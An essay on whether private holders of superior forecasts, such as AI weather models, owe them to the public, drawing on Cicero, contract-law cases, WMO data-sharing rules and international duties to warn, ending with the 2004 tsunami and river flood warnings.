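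Ordinary temperature forecasts save lives too. *Fatal Errors* (2023), by Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine, compares forecasts with deaths across the United States over twelve years. Forecasts that were too mild increased deaths, while forecasts that were too extreme did not reduce them. Making forecasts 50 per cent more accurate would therefore save about 2,200 lives a year. If the too-extreme forecasts had led people to take more care, and so prevented as many deaths as the too-mild ones caused, better accuracy would not have reduced deaths overall.

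Most Americans can see a forecast on their phones, and many can turn on the air conditioning or drive inland. The same improvement in forecasts would probably save fewer lives per person in a place where people hear the forecast late or have nowhere cooler to go. Even within the United States, a total saving of $5 billion per hurricane could go mainly to people who own houses and can pay to board them up.

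## Deciding whether the holder owes the forecast to others

Better hurricane forecasts may save billions of dollars per storm, but that does not prove a company with the best model must give its forecasts away. Philosophers argued over a similar case more than two thousand years ago, and Cicero retells it in the third book of *On Duties*. An honest merchant arrives from Alexandria with a full cargo of grain at Rhodes, where food is short and grain is extremely expensive. On the way he passed other grain ships bound for Rhodes. The buyers don't know about those ships, so he can forecast the price of grain a few days ahead and they cannot. May he say nothing and sell at today's price?

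The Stoic philosopher Diogenes of Babylon thought a merchant selling grain to hungry people did not have to tell them that more was on its way. In his view, a seller must declare whatever defects the law requires and must not deceive anyone, but otherwise he may get the best price he can. Diogenes distinguished concealing something from not mentioning it, and denied that people must tell others everything that would be useful to them. His pupil Antipater disagreed. He argued that people are born to serve the community, so the merchant must not hide the coming supply from his buyers. Diogenes replied that if fellowship goes that far, nobody owns anything, and the merchant should give his grain away instead of selling it.

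Cicero sided with Antipater. He accepted that silence alone is not concealment, but held that it becomes concealment when someone, for his own profit, keeps others ignorant of something they have an interest in knowing.

Most later writers on natural law sided with Diogenes. The French jurist Pothier set out their reasons in a passage reproduced in the printed report of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). They held that the merchant's profit was a fair reward for arriving first and risking his cargo. Telling the buyers what he knew would be an act of kindness, which people owe only to those in distress, and the Rhodians lacked grain but not money. These writers also cited Joseph in the Bible, who alone knew that years of famine were coming and bought a fifth of Egypt's grain without warning the Egyptians. Pothier had doubts, because a merchant who charges 100 for a cask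 that he knows will be worth 20 in two days cannot honestly think the exchange fair.

The claim that the Rhodians had money is also doubtful, since a famine hurts the poor first. A family that knew about the ships could borrow a little flour and wait two days instead of selling its furniture to buy grain. One medieval answer, which lies between the two positions, is that the merchant would act very well by telling the Rhodians, but they cannot demand it as a matter of justice. The same may be true of a forecaster whose forecast would do others a great deal of good.

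### The tobacco bought at sunrise

*Laidlaw v. Organ* concerned a much shorter lead. On the night of 18 February 1815, three men brought news to New Orleans from the British fleet that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. One of them published the news in a handbill at eight the next morning, but the brother of another had already told a merchant, Hector Organ. Soon after sunrise, Organ went to Peter Laidlaw & Co. and agreed to buy 111 large barrels of tobacco for $7,544.69. The brother had a one-third interest in the purchase. The seller, Francis Girault, asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. According to the sellers' lawyer, Organ did not answer.

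The news raised the value of the tobacco by 30 to 50 per cent, so Organ stood to gain between about $2,260 and $3,770 from a lead of perhaps an hour or two. The firm took the tobacco back, and he sued. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Organ did not have to pass on the news. He thought a rule requiring disclosure would be hard to limit "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". But he added that neither side may say or do anything to mislead the other. The trial judge had ordered the jury to find for Organ, and the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had deceived Girault.

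The words "equally accessible" hardly describe Organ's news, which he got from a messenger's brother, and they describe the forecasts of a company with its own satellites even less well. Girault might have heard the news if he had been luckier or got up earlier, but a county in Florida cannot build a global weather model. Organ's own lawyer conceded that people have moral duties beyond those that courts can enforce. Marshall's ruling is about when a court should undo a sale, so one can accept it and still think Organ behaved badly.

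### Knowledge gained by effort or by chance

The American legal scholar Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, proposed that a duty to disclose information should depend on how people usually acquire it. An analyst who studies a company's accounts uses his time and years of training to learn what he knows, while a bus passenger may overhear a business secret without trying. If the law made both reveal what they knew before trading on it, the analyst would have little reason to keep studying accounts, and society would lose a good deal. Society would lose little by imposing the same duty on the passenger, who would take the bus anyway.

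In this theory, a right to stay silent works like a property right. Patents cannot protect news that will be public within hours, so Kronman thought silence was the only workable way to protect it. He found that American court decisions fit the theory. In *Neill v. Shamburg*, an oil producer bought his partner's half of a lease for $550 after ordering his workers not to mention his valuable well on neighbouring land. The producer had reportedly spent about $150,000 developing the area, and the court let the sale stand.

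Nobody knows whether Organ had cultivated useful friends for years or just happened to have one. Finding out in every case would be expensive, so Kronman suggested one rule for each type of information. Market news usually comes from deliberate search, so traders may keep it to themselves. A private weather model also takes deliberate work. The merchant of Rhodes is closer to the bus passenger, because he saw the other ships on a voyage he was making anyway. Kronman's distinction would support Cicero's verdict if applied to the merchant's case alone, but the general rule for market news would let him keep quiet.

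Pavan and Tirole (2022), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, tested the idea with a mathematical model in which people can investigate before signing a contract. In the model, compulsory disclosure was always the best rule for information that came without effort. It was the best rule for information that someone had worked to get only under strong conditions, because people who must reveal what they find will search less. They may also hide what they discover after signing if they cannot prove they did not know it before.

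Pavan and Tirole also cite Steven Shavell's earlier result that compulsory disclosure discourages buyers, but not sellers, from looking for valuable information. A landowner who finds oil wants to announce it because the news raises the price of the land, while a buyer who announces it has to pay that higher price. A trader who buys grain on a private drought forecast is in the buyer's position, so a duty to disclose would weaken his reason to forecast.

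All this concerns the parties to a contract. Kronman notes that where there is no contract, the better-informed person usually has no legal duty to speak. People in the path of a cyclone have bought nothing from the company that can forecast it, so any duty towards them needs a different basis.

### The case for sharing

Antipater compared a seller who hides the faults of a house with someone who refuses to show a lost traveller the way, an offence that Athens punished with public curses. A company that sees a storm turning towards a town could also help, by sending the town its forecast at almost no cost. Suppose that evacuating the town costs $2 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if the storm hit. The official forecast puts the chance of a hit at 5 per cent, so the expected harm is $1 million and the town does not evacuate. The company's forecast puts the chance at 30 per cent.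 If that is right, the expected harm is $6 million, and the company's silence costs the town $4 million on average, after subtracting the cost of evacuating.

Unlike giving a traveller directions, forecasting the weather is a continuing task, and running a forecast service means paying for computers and for staff who answer the telephone at night. The duty to rescue therefore covers passing on what one already knows about an emergency, but it is a weak basis for demanding a permanent free service.

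Public funding gives people another kind of claim to a forecast. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that AI systems in general, when trained on publicly produced knowledge, should not be open only to those who can pay, and compares them with public libraries. Most AI weather models fit this description, because they were trained on a public reanalysis and start from a public analysis. The holder can reply that using public data does not oblige them to share the forecast, just as a haulier who uses public roads does not owe the public his cargo, and that everyone else had the same data and could have built the same model.

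That is a good answer to anyone who demands the whole model for free, but hauliers do pay road taxes. Some of the countries whose weather balloons supply data for the public analysis are too poor to buy a private forecast based on it. It seems fair to give them something back, such as a free forecast of dangerous storms. A public body that wants more than this can attach conditions when it hands out the data, which is fairer than making a claim after a company has spent its money.

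A forecast also differs from grain in that sharing does not use it up. A second town can read the same storm forecast without leaving less for the first. Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues (2026), in *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services*, give this as one reason why observation networks and reanalyses resemble public goods, along with high fixed costs and importance for security. But high fixed costs also help the holder's case, because somebody has to pay for the first copy of a forecast even if every further copy is free. In a market, sharing also uses up the holder's advantage, as with Hirshleifer's informed person, who gained only as long as nobody else knew. The argument for sharing is therefore strong for forecasts that help people protect themselves, but weak for those that help one trader beat another.

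A holder who has already shared a forecast may owe others more than one who never did. If a weather service closes its own hurricane research because a company supplies better forecasts, and the company then stops supplying them, the service is worse off than if it had never received them. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (2026) describes an AI warning system that depends on the quality of data from the American public forecast model, and cautions that such systems do not replace national agencies. A decision by the American government could therefore weaken warnings in Africa, even if nobody there had a say in it.

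Companies that share a forecast should have to give notice before they stop, but they should not have to share it for ever, because careful companies would then never start. The notice should last as long as users need to find a replacement, which may be a few weeks for a forecast delivered over the internet and years for a satellite. By that standard, the five weeks' notice that the US Defense Department gave forecasters in 2025 was far too short.

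### The case for keeping the forecast

The holder's best argument is that nobody will build a good model without a reward. Kronman admitted that a right to silence may lead people to spend too much on information, as Hirshleifer had warned, but he preferred that risk to the certainty that people would produce too little without the right. The effect of a duty to share depends on how much profit the model makes. A duty that takes away $3 million a year would end a model that costs $10 million a year and earns $12 million, but not one that costs the same and earns $100 million. Google has released its cyclone model without any general duty to do so, probably because it benefits in other ways, such as reputation. A hedge fund that earns money only from trading may have no such benefits, so we can infer little from Google's decision about what the fund would do.

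Diogenes used a separate argument based on ownership, and the court in *Neill v. Shamburg* also thought that people may keep their business to themselves. But owning something doesn't remove the duty to help others with it. A man who owns a boat still has to pick up a drowning swimmer, and he still owns the boat afterwards. Kronman defended silence because people produce more information when they can profit from staying silent about it. That defence no longer applies once a trader has sold his grain and taken his profit, because keeping quiet about the coming flood then rewards nobody.

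Sharing can also do harm. In Zimbabwe, farmers left fields empty after newspapers exaggerated a forecast. A town that receives five conflicting forecasts may ignore the one that matters. *Taking Information Seriously*, an article on contract law, argues for much closer legal scrutiny of the costs and benefits of disclosure. Disclosure can also create legal risk. Larosa and three colleagues rated risks to climate services from 1 to 4. They gave unresolved liability for AI errors in services for end users an average of 3, meaning lasting and costly damage. The rating is rough, since all four agreed on only 4 of 72 items. Still, a company will probably keep its forecasts to itself if people can sue it over a false alarm but not for staying silent.

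The risk that a forecast is wrong is mainly a reason to send it to the national weather service, which can compare it with others before warning anyone. The risk is a less convincing excuse for withholding the forecast when it comes from a fund that stakes millions on it. The fund may still be sincere, because a forecast that is right 55 per cent of the time can make money over hundreds of trades but may be too unreliable for a mayor deciding whether to order a single evacuation.

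Finally, the holder can say that protecting people is the state's job. Many in the field would agree. In *Public mandate, private algorithms*, Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues (2026) call for a publicly funded European climate service that runs on public AI infrastructure. In a longer study, they propose that public bodies provide core data and early warnings, while companies compete to sell specialised services. This arrangement is right for regular supply, because taxes spread the cost over everyone. If the state wants a forecast every six hours, a company can fairly ask it to pay.

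The argument does not settle what the company should do when it alone sees the storm turn. The company should then tell the weather service what it has seen and discuss money later, because a state cannot buy a forecast it does not know about. A state that holds the forecast cannot use the argument to justify withholding it from its own citizens.

### Five questions to ask about a forecast

These arguments lead to five questions:

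1. How grave is the harm that people could avoid with the forecast? Death and hunger count most. A loss that is simply another person's gain counts least.
2. Can those people get the knowledge elsewhere in time? The comparison is with the best forecast open to them, for the same quantity and lead time.
3. Can they act on it, or can somebody act for them?
4. What does sharing cost the holder? Lost profit matters mainly if the holder would stop forecasting without it.
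5. How much of the forecast did the public pay for?

A private holder has no duty to share if the harm is slight, if a public forecast is just as good, or if nobody can act on the knowledge. When the harm is grave, the knowledge is not available elsewhere, and people can act on it, the holder owes them at least a warning through the weather service or another responsible body. The cost then determines how much more the holder must provide and whether it may ask for payment. The more the public contributed to the forecast, the more of the cost the holder should bear. Taxpayers have paid for a national weather service's whole forecast, so the service needs a good reason to withhold even an ordinary rain forecast.

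| | Cyclone track | Trader's drought forecast | Wind-power forecast | Share-price forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Deaths, ruined homes | From higher prices to hunger | Usually penalties for a power company | One investor's loss, another's gain |
| Available elsewhere? | Partly | Partly, from public seasonal forecasts and prices | Usually | Often not |
| Can people act? | Yes, with transport and shelter | Best before planting | Yes | Only by trading |
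| Cost of sharing | Low | Possibly the whole profit | Moderate | The whole profit |
| Public contribution | Large | Often large | Often large | Usually small |
| Duty to share? | Yes | Only if hunger threatens | Rarely | No |

The holder of a cyclone forecast owes others only the parts that are more accurate than the public forecast. In the Atlantic in 2025, Google's forecasts were more accurate than the National Hurricane Center's for three-day tracks but not for intensity. Withholding the track forecast could have led to deaths, while withholding the intensity forecast would have done little harm. Google shares both, so it already meets the test. A forecast may help less in poorer countries because, as Mozaffari and colleagues point out, even a precise one gives little protection to people without solid shelter.

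Whether the trader owes anyone his forecast depends mostly on where the drought will be. If it will only make breakfast cereal more expensive in rich countries, he owes nobody his forecast. If it threatens a country where most families eat what they grow, he should tell its government, even if crops have already been planted. A government with no other warning could still use his to stop food exports, which Zimbabwe failed to do in 1991. He would not have to explain his model or share next year's forecast. The profit he gives up would not be a loss to society, since most of it would have come from people who sold to him too cheaply.

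Wind power is an easier case. A company that overestimates tomorrow's wind pays a penalty, but this is not a disaster. In the *EnergyBench* trial, the grid operators' own forecasts beat the best single AI models, so a private forecaster will seldom know something that the operator needs. A company would have a stronger reason to share its forecast if it saw, on a freezing evening, that the wind would drop across a whole region and the operator had not noticed. A blackout could then reach hospitals, and warning the operator would take only a phone call.

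A share-price forecast is the clearest example of a forecast the holder can keep private. If everyone learns that a share will rise, its price rises at once and there is nothing left to prevent. Pavan and Tirole cite a textbook by Cooter and Ulen that draws a similar distinction between productive facts, which help people use things better, and redistributive facts, which only change who gets the money. Cooter and Ulen see no duty to disclose redistributive facts. The investor still may not lie, as Marshall said of Organ. And if he expects a drug company's shares to fall because he has found that its drug is dangerous, he should report the danger, though he can keep the price forecast to himself.

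### Where the answer stays open

Whether people can get the knowledge elsewhere may differ from one building to the next. Google's ten-hour lead over the National Hurricane Center's 48-hour track forecasts could determine whether a hospital that needs 55 hours to move its patients can evacuate them in time, but it makes little difference to a family that can drive away in three hours. The holder cannot judge this from its error statistics and would have to ask the people concerned.

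The question about acting has an uncomfortable result, because if a holder owes nothing to people who cannot use a forecast, it owes least to the poorest. A relief agency or someone else can often act for them, for example by sending buses or food. Where nobody will act for them, a forecast does little good, and Mozaffari and colleagues argue that spending on basic public health may help more than predicting disease. Some may still feel that people have a right to know what is about to happen to them, even if they can only say goodbye, and the five questions do not cover that right.

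Public contributions are also hard to measure. Google's model required both the public reanalysis and Google's own work, so no calculation can show what share of the result the public deserves. One can compare what each side spent, but much of the public money went on satellites and weather stations that governments would have wanted anyway.

The trader's case is hard even when hunger threatens, because the test does not settle whether he may buy grain before he warns the government. If he buys first, he still has an incentive to forecast, but the government pays more for its imports. A rule that made him warn first might take away the profit that paid for the forecast. He will probably say that he would stop forecasting under that rule, and nobody else can check whether he means it.

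## What the rules on weather data require

A holder may have a moral duty to share a forecast and still be legally free to withhold it, so judging a case also requires knowing the existing rules. For weather, the main rules are those of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which has 193 member states and territories. Applying them to a forecast means asking who holds it, whether it belongs to a category that members must share, and whether the holder may attach conditions. Because of a past dispute over money, what the rules require depends much more on who made the forecast than on how many lives it could save.

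### The bargain of 1995

For most of the twentieth century, national weather services exchanged their observations for free. In the 1980s several governments, mainly in western Europe, began telling their services to earn part of their budgets by selling data and forecasts. The services then had to compete with companies that used the services' own readings. A company could take the observations a country had shared and offer that country's airlines a cheaper forecast than the national service did. Some services wanted to share less, but the United States, which gave away its public weather data, wanted free exchange to continue.

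The World Meteorological Congress, the assembly of all WMO members, settled the dispute in 1995 with Resolution 40. Members had to exchange "essential" data, such as basic surface and balloon observations, free and without restriction. They were also meant to share "additional" data, but could forbid recipients from re-exporting it for commercial use. A service with a dense network of weather stations could therefore send all its readings to a neighbour for public forecasts and stop a company there from selling them abroad.

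The compromise kept the exchange going and protected the services' sales, but it gave members little reason to share more than the minimum. In an FAQ about its planned new policy, the WMO (2021) conceded that outdated rules had gradually eroded exchange.

### What members must share

In October 2021 Congress replaced Resolution 40, along with separate resolutions on water and climate, with the Unified Data Policy (WMO, 2021), which also covers oceans, ice, the composition of the atmosphere and space weather. The policy keeps the two categories of data but renames them "core" and "recommended". Members must provide core data ("shall") but are only advised to provide recommended data ("should"), and they may place conditions on recommended data, such as a licence.

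Anyone may use, re-use and pass on core data without charge or conditions. A provider can still recover the cost of copying and delivery, and a request to name the source does not count as a condition. A company that sells forecasts therefore gets core data on the same terms as a university or a foreign weather service.

Besides observations, core data include the analyses and forecasts that designated centres produce with their global models, and the reanalyses listed in the WMO's manuals. This matters most to countries that cannot run a global model. They supply observations and have a right to the resulting forecasts.

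For satellite data, "shall" is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because satellite measurements become core data only if the satellite's operator agrees. So whether the US Defense Department would have broken the policy by cutting off data from its weather satellites in 2025 depends on what the United States had agreed to supply, not on how badly forecasters needed it.

The policy names only broad categories and leaves the details to the WMO's technical regulations. The WMO explained before the vote that the policy would not, in principle, create new obligations by itself. The relevant manual specifies whether a particular measurement or forecast is core, and Congress can amend that manual without renegotiating the policy.

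AI forecasts fit awkwardly into these categories. The policy's definition of a prediction covers the output of "numerical or statistical" models, which is broad enough to include AI models. But the core category refers to "numerical weather prediction" systems, a term that traditionally means physics-based models. A designated centre's AI forecast is therefore data under the policy, but it is not clearly core data until a manual lists it. The policy probably does not cover model weights, because it applies to data that describe the past, present or future state of the Earth, and weights do not. A public centre could comply fully by sharing its forecasts and still keep its model secret.

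| Item | Status under the 2021 policy | May the holder set conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon reading from the basic global network | Core | No |
| Listed global forecast from a designated centre | Core | No |
| Reading from an extra station in a regional network | Recommended | Yes |
| Observations that a weather service buys from a company | Core if the service declares them so | Not if they are core, so the service needs a licence that allows free exchange |
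| Weights of an AI model | Probably outside the policy | Yes |
| A company's own forecast | Outside the policy | Yes |

### Discretion and reciprocity

The members acknowledged in the policy that a government that has "done its utmost" to carry out Congress's decisions may decide, under its own laws, how to release its data, including core data, and how much to release. The WMO monitors compliance, but it set no deadline for changing national laws, and the policy contains no penalties.

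In the same clause, the members warned that exchange cannot last without reciprocity. To see why, suppose that 100 similar countries each run a balloon station for $200,000 a year. Each station improves forecasts, bringing $1 million a year in benefits, of which $50,000 stays at home and the rest is spread evenly over the other 99 countries. Every country then pays $200,000 and receives $1 million. But a country that closes its own station saves $200,000 and loses only $50,000, so it gains $150,000 as long as the others keep theirs open. If every country closes its station for this reason, none of them has any observations.

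The obvious sanction would be to stop sending forecasts to a country that sends no observations. This might work against a rich country that withholds its readings, but a poor country that can't afford to launch weather balloons would lose its forecasts and still be unable to launch any.

### Gaps in the observing network and who pays to fill them

At the same session in 2021, Congress approved requirements for the Global Basic Observing Network (GBON), the minimum set of stations that global models need. Members must run surface stations no more than about 200 km apart, reporting every hour, and balloon stations no more than about 500 km apart, launching twice a day. The requirements took effect in 2023. In 2022, the poorest countries and small island states supplied less than a tenth of the observations that GBON required.

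Poverty explains only part of the unevenness. In 2021 the WMO published a map of the surface pressure readings that had reached forecasting centres on one day in April, and called its members' application of the existing data rules "highly inconsistent". A blank area on the map can mean nobody took a measurement, or somebody took one and did not send it. A government can fix the second problem cheaply by changing its rules, but the first requires equipment, trained staff and a steady supply of balloons.

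The WMO, the UN Development Programme and the UN Environment Programme set up the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) to deal with the first problem. It makes grants to design national networks and to build or repair stations, and then contributes to the stations' running costs as long as the data arrive. This continued funding is important because new stations often stop reporting when an aid project ends. In the example of the 100 countries, any payment above $150,000 a year would make it worthwhile for a country to keep its station open, and the other countries would gain $950,000 from it. Calling the payment aid is a little misleading, because those countries would be buying better forecasts for themselves.

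SOFF depends on donors, though, and the WMO is also short of money. In June 2026 its Executive Council, which runs the organization between Congresses, sorted planned work into three tiers and postponed the lowest. In a letter to foreign ministers, the WMO (2026) also reported the Council's concern over unpaid contributions. The WMO's president, Abdulla al Mandous, has urged investment in the "WMO Commons", which the WMO describes as a global financing mechanism for the shared infrastructure behind every forecast.

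### How the European Centre gave up charging

For many years, ECMWF charged for its forecasts. Member states funded it, and their weather services received the forecasts in return. Companies bought licences. Weather services in other countries got a limited selection free through the WMO.

The Centre changed this in stages. In 2020 it made hundreds of forecast charts free. In January 2022 it released a first set of real-time forecast data under a licence that permits commercial use if the user credits the source. On 1 October 2025 it extended open licensing to its entire real-time catalogue. Users who want the full high-resolution feed still pay for delivery, as the WMO's definition of "without charge" allows. European Union law pushed national services in the same direction by listing weather data among the public data that governments must release free.

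According to the policy's guidelines, studies in several countries have found that the benefits of open data far exceed the lost sales. But the benefits go to farmers, airlines and software companies, while the weather service loses the income. If the treasury does not replace that income, the service may have to close stations, which would make the open data worse. ECMWF could afford to open its data because its member states already paid most of its costs.

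Poorer countries may need more help than an open licence gives them. Snell (2026), in *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services*, reports that ECMWF has also made a "WMO Support Dataset", developed through SOFF, free to all WMO members.

ECMWF gave up some bargaining power when it opened its catalogue. Google's cyclone model starts from ECMWF's analysis, so ECMWF might once have asked for Google's forecasts in exchange for the data. Under the open licence, it can ask only for credit and a delivery charge.

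### Companies outside the policy

The policy applies to states and, through them, to their designated centres. A company can take core data without charge, build a model that beats every public one and keep the forecasts to itself. In the WMO guidelines on companies, members suggested only that private firms consider sharing in return "where economically justified", especially data needed to save lives. A firm that considers sharing and finds it unprofitable can decline and still follow the guidelines.

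The rules can affect companies indirectly. The members wrote that compliance by "all national entities" is essential, so a government could require a company on its territory to share its data, although that duty would come from national law. They also urged one another to help data from every sector cross borders during disasters. A weather service can buy a company's data under a licence that allows it to pass them on. A company's forecast can also inform an official forecast that is shared freely. The National Hurricane Center is a designated WMO centre, so its public-safety advisories are core data, including anything in them that its forecasters learned from Google's model. Other countries receive the advisories but have no right to the model's 1,000 scenarios.

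### What WMO bodies decided about AI

In June 2025 the WMO invited Google, Microsoft, the weather company AccuWeather and others to a consultation. They said they wanted to work with national weather services, not compete with them (WMO, 2025). They also wanted to protect the investment behind their models by publishing only enough detail to show that the models work. In return, according to the slides in WMO's *Highlights of OCP-6 on AI* (2025), companies would have to commit to transparency and to keeping their forecasts available before the WMO could build them into its network of forecasting centres. Continued availability matters most to small weather services, which might come to depend on a company's forecast.

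The Executive Council met the same week and created a Joint Advisory Group on AI, according to the WMO. In October 2025 an extraordinary session of Congress adopted Resolutions 3 and 4 on AI, listed in WMO's *Cg-Ext(2025) resolutions* (2025). Resolution 4 calls on governments, companies and universities to collaborate on AI. In a draft circulated in July, the WMO (2025) asked them to share AI models, tools and data openly, to train staff in poorer countries and to credit the weather services whose data they use. It also reminded them that governments had paid for the underlying infrastructure, but did not ask for money. According to the WMO's (2025) summary, the final version stresses open data, open-source tools and principles on intellectual property. Those aims can conflict, and a company that prefers to keep its model closed can decline to share it.

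Resolution 3 may have more effect in the long run. Under it, the WMO will write a new strategy for bringing AI into its network of forecasting centres (WMO, *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*, 2025). In *Forecasting the Future*, Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) expect companies and universities to contribute forecasts to the network, but write that how they would do so is still under study. Michel Jean is president of the WMO's Infrastructure Commission, which is responsible for the network. A company that joined could accept duties that no state has imposed on it, such as a fixed notice period before it withdraws a forecast. The WMO could also list the company's forecasts as core data, but the company would then have to give them away, so it might prefer not to join.

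The WMO took few visible steps on this in 2026. Its summary for foreign ministers of the June Executive Council meeting mentions no decision on AI or companies. The WMO (2026) announced that its Infrastructure Commission had approved technical regulations in November for the system that carries weather data between members. The regulations should mean that fewer readings arrive late or in an unreadable format. The next Congress meets in June 2027 and could amend the rules on who must share data.

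### Whether public data should come with conditions

In the World Bank's *Four conditions for AI in weather forecasts to deliver for development*, the bank's chief climate economist, Stéphane Hallegatte, proposes that countries make sure new AI users of weather data contribute to the data system "in kind and in cash". He fears that private forecasters will otherwise draw budgets away from the public agencies, which are often the only ones that pay for basic observations. A contribution in kind might be weather stations, computing time or a free storm forecast. Hallegatte does not say how large the contributions should be or who would collect them.

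Reciprocity is one reason to support the proposal. If exchange among states collapses when too many of them take data without giving any, a company that does the same adds to the strain, even though its use leaves no less data for others. Setting terms in advance is also fairer than making demands later, and some contributions, such as cyclone tracks that a company already computes, would require very little extra work.

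The 2021 policy bars members from attaching conditions to core data. A public body can therefore ask companies for something in return only when it provides recommended data or services such as support. Congress could change the policy, but a government that began charging for core data on its own would encourage others to do the same and restart the quarrel of the 1990s.

Under an open licence, a provider can't reliably charge the largest companies while sparing researchers and small weather services, because anyone who receives the data may pass them on to a large company. To prevent this, the provider would have to forbid everyone from sharing the data, as members did with additional data under Resolution 40. The ban would hurt a start-up or a weather service in a poor country more than it would hurt Google, which could afford to pay. A company that objected to one centre's terms could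 also start its model from another centre's free analysis, although its forecasts might be less accurate.

These objections rule out charging for core data, but they do not apply to every kind of contribution. Governments can raise the money through taxes, which a company owes regardless of which analysis it uses. They can ask for forecasts and notice periods when they buy a company's services or admit it to the WMO's network. No country has yet shown that AI companies would accept such terms on a large scale.

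The money would also have to reach the people who take the measurements. If a company paid ECMWF for its analysis, a country that launched a weather balloon in the Sahel would receive nothing unless a fund such as SOFF passed on some of the money. Hallegatte wants local users to provide part of the funding instead, because an agency that depends on nearby farmers and power companies has a reason to measure what they need. But those users can pay the least in the poorest countries.

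## Warnings that cross borders

The WMO's rules govern the routine exchange of weather data, but a state may also foresee a particular disaster in another country. An early ruling on what the state must then do came after two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, on 22 October 1946. More than 40 sailors died. Britain sued, and the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* went against Albania.

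The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it inferred from Albania's behaviour that Albania knew about them. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, Albania kept such a "jealous watch" on its waters that it was unlikely to have missed the minelaying, and once it knew of the minefield, it protested about the British fleet but not about the mines. Albania should therefore have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching ships. *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case* (IILJ, 2016) gives three grounds for this duty: "elementary considerations of humanity", the freedom of maritime communication, and each state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of others.

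Only the first ground clearly helps people in the path of a foreign cyclone. Albania also knew of a danger that already existed in its own waters, while a forecaster knows only the probability of a danger elsewhere. The court's way of proving knowledge might apply more easily to forecasts. A state that clears its own beaches an hour before a wave reaches its neighbour would struggle to deny that it foresaw the danger.

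### What the treaties and principles cover

States agreed to a more precise duty to warn after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. By September, governments had adopted a convention on early notification. A state must notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must also pass on the weather forecasts needed to predict where the radioactive material will go. But this duty falls only on the state responsible for the plant, so the convention would not have required Sweden to warn Finland about the fallout it had detected.

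The UN General Assembly's *Principles Relating to Remote Sensing of the Earth from Outer Space* (1986) come closer to a general duty to share a predictive advantage. Under Principle XI, states that have identified satellite information useful to a country facing a natural disaster "shall" send it as promptly as possible. The definition of remote sensing greatly limits this duty, because it covers only observation of the Earth's surface to improve the management of natural resources, land use or environmental protection. That includes a survey satellite that photographs a swelling glacial lake, but excludes military satellites and probably weather satellites that measure the air. A state that has the images but has not examined them has no duty to send them. UN General Assembly records show that the resolution passed without a vote. Such resolutions do not bind states as treaties do, though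 some lawyers think these principles have become customary law.

In 2016 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts proposals for new international law, completed 18 articles on protecting people in disasters. They would oblige each state to reduce disaster risk, including by running early warning systems, and to cooperate with others. No article explicitly requires a country that foresees a disaster abroad to warn the people there. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to turn the articles into a binding treaty by the end of 2027, so negotiators could still add such a duty.

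| What a state knows | Must it warn the other country? |
|---|---|
| There are mines in its own waters | Yes, under the Corfu Channel ruling |
| Its own nuclear plant may send radioactive material abroad | Yes, if it has joined the 1986 convention |
| Its land-survey satellite shows a dangerous glacial lake abroad | The UN principles call for it, but are not a treaty |
| Its weather model predicts a cyclone abroad | No general treaty duty, though WMO rules may require it to share the forecast |
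| A flood is moving down a shared river | It depends mainly on the agreement for that river |

A 1997 UN convention requires states to notify their neighbours of river emergencies without delay. China voted against it, India and Pakistan abstained, and none of the three has joined.

### The tsunami of 2004

Knowledge of a danger does not help people whom nobody can reach. At 00:59 Universal Time on 26 December 2004, an earthquake off northern Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The US-run Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii detected the earthquake and, within 15 minutes, sent a bulletin to countries around the Pacific, correctly telling them that they were in no danger.

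The centre first estimated the magnitude at 8.0, but later estimates were at least 9.1. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released roughly 45 times as much as the first estimate implied. An hour after the earthquake, the staff raised their estimate to 8.5 and mentioned a possible tsunami near the epicentre. They had no instruments in the Indian Ocean that could quickly confirm a wave, and no list of officials in the region to telephone.

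The first waves reached the Indonesian city of Banda Aceh in about 20 minutes, too soon for a warning from Hawaii to help. They took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, where more than 30,000 people died, many of them within a short walk of safety. But a call to the capital would have saved few of them unless somebody there could quickly alert people on the beaches.

The clearest failure was in Somalia, where the waves killed nearly 300 people even though they arrived about seven hours after the earthquake, when the destruction in Sri Lanka was already in the news. In Kenya, where officials cleared beaches, one person died. On Simeulue, an Indonesian island near the epicentre, people knew from stories about a tsunami in 1907 to run uphill when the ground shook hard. Seven of the island's roughly 78,000 people died.

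UNESCO's oceanographic commission then organised a warning system for the Indian Ocean. Since 2011, centres in Australia, India and Indonesia have each computed tsunami forecasts for the whole ocean and sent them to the other countries. Seabed pressure sensors and tide gauges show whether a wave has formed. Each country's own centre decides whether to warn its public. After an earthquake of magnitude 8.6 off Sumatra in April 2012, warnings went out within minutes. The tsunami was small, but many people in Banda Aceh tried to flee by car and got stuck in traffic, where a larger wave could have caught them.

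Some of the data that tsunami centres use come from a network governments built to detect secret nuclear tests. The Vienna-based organisation preparing for the nuclear-test-ban treaty runs seismometers and underwater microphones around the world, which also record earthquakes. In 2004 it had no arrangement for sending these recordings to tsunami centres. Its member states approved a trial in March 2005 and a permanent arrangement in 2006, and centres in more than a dozen countries now receive the data. Governments had considered the information sensitive, but they could share the part that could save lives and still use the network to detect nuclear tests.

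### Rivers where the forecast lies upstream

On a large river, a downstream country can often forecast a flood simply by learning how high the water is upstream:

lead time = distance to the upstream gauge ÷ speed of the flood − delay in receiving the reading

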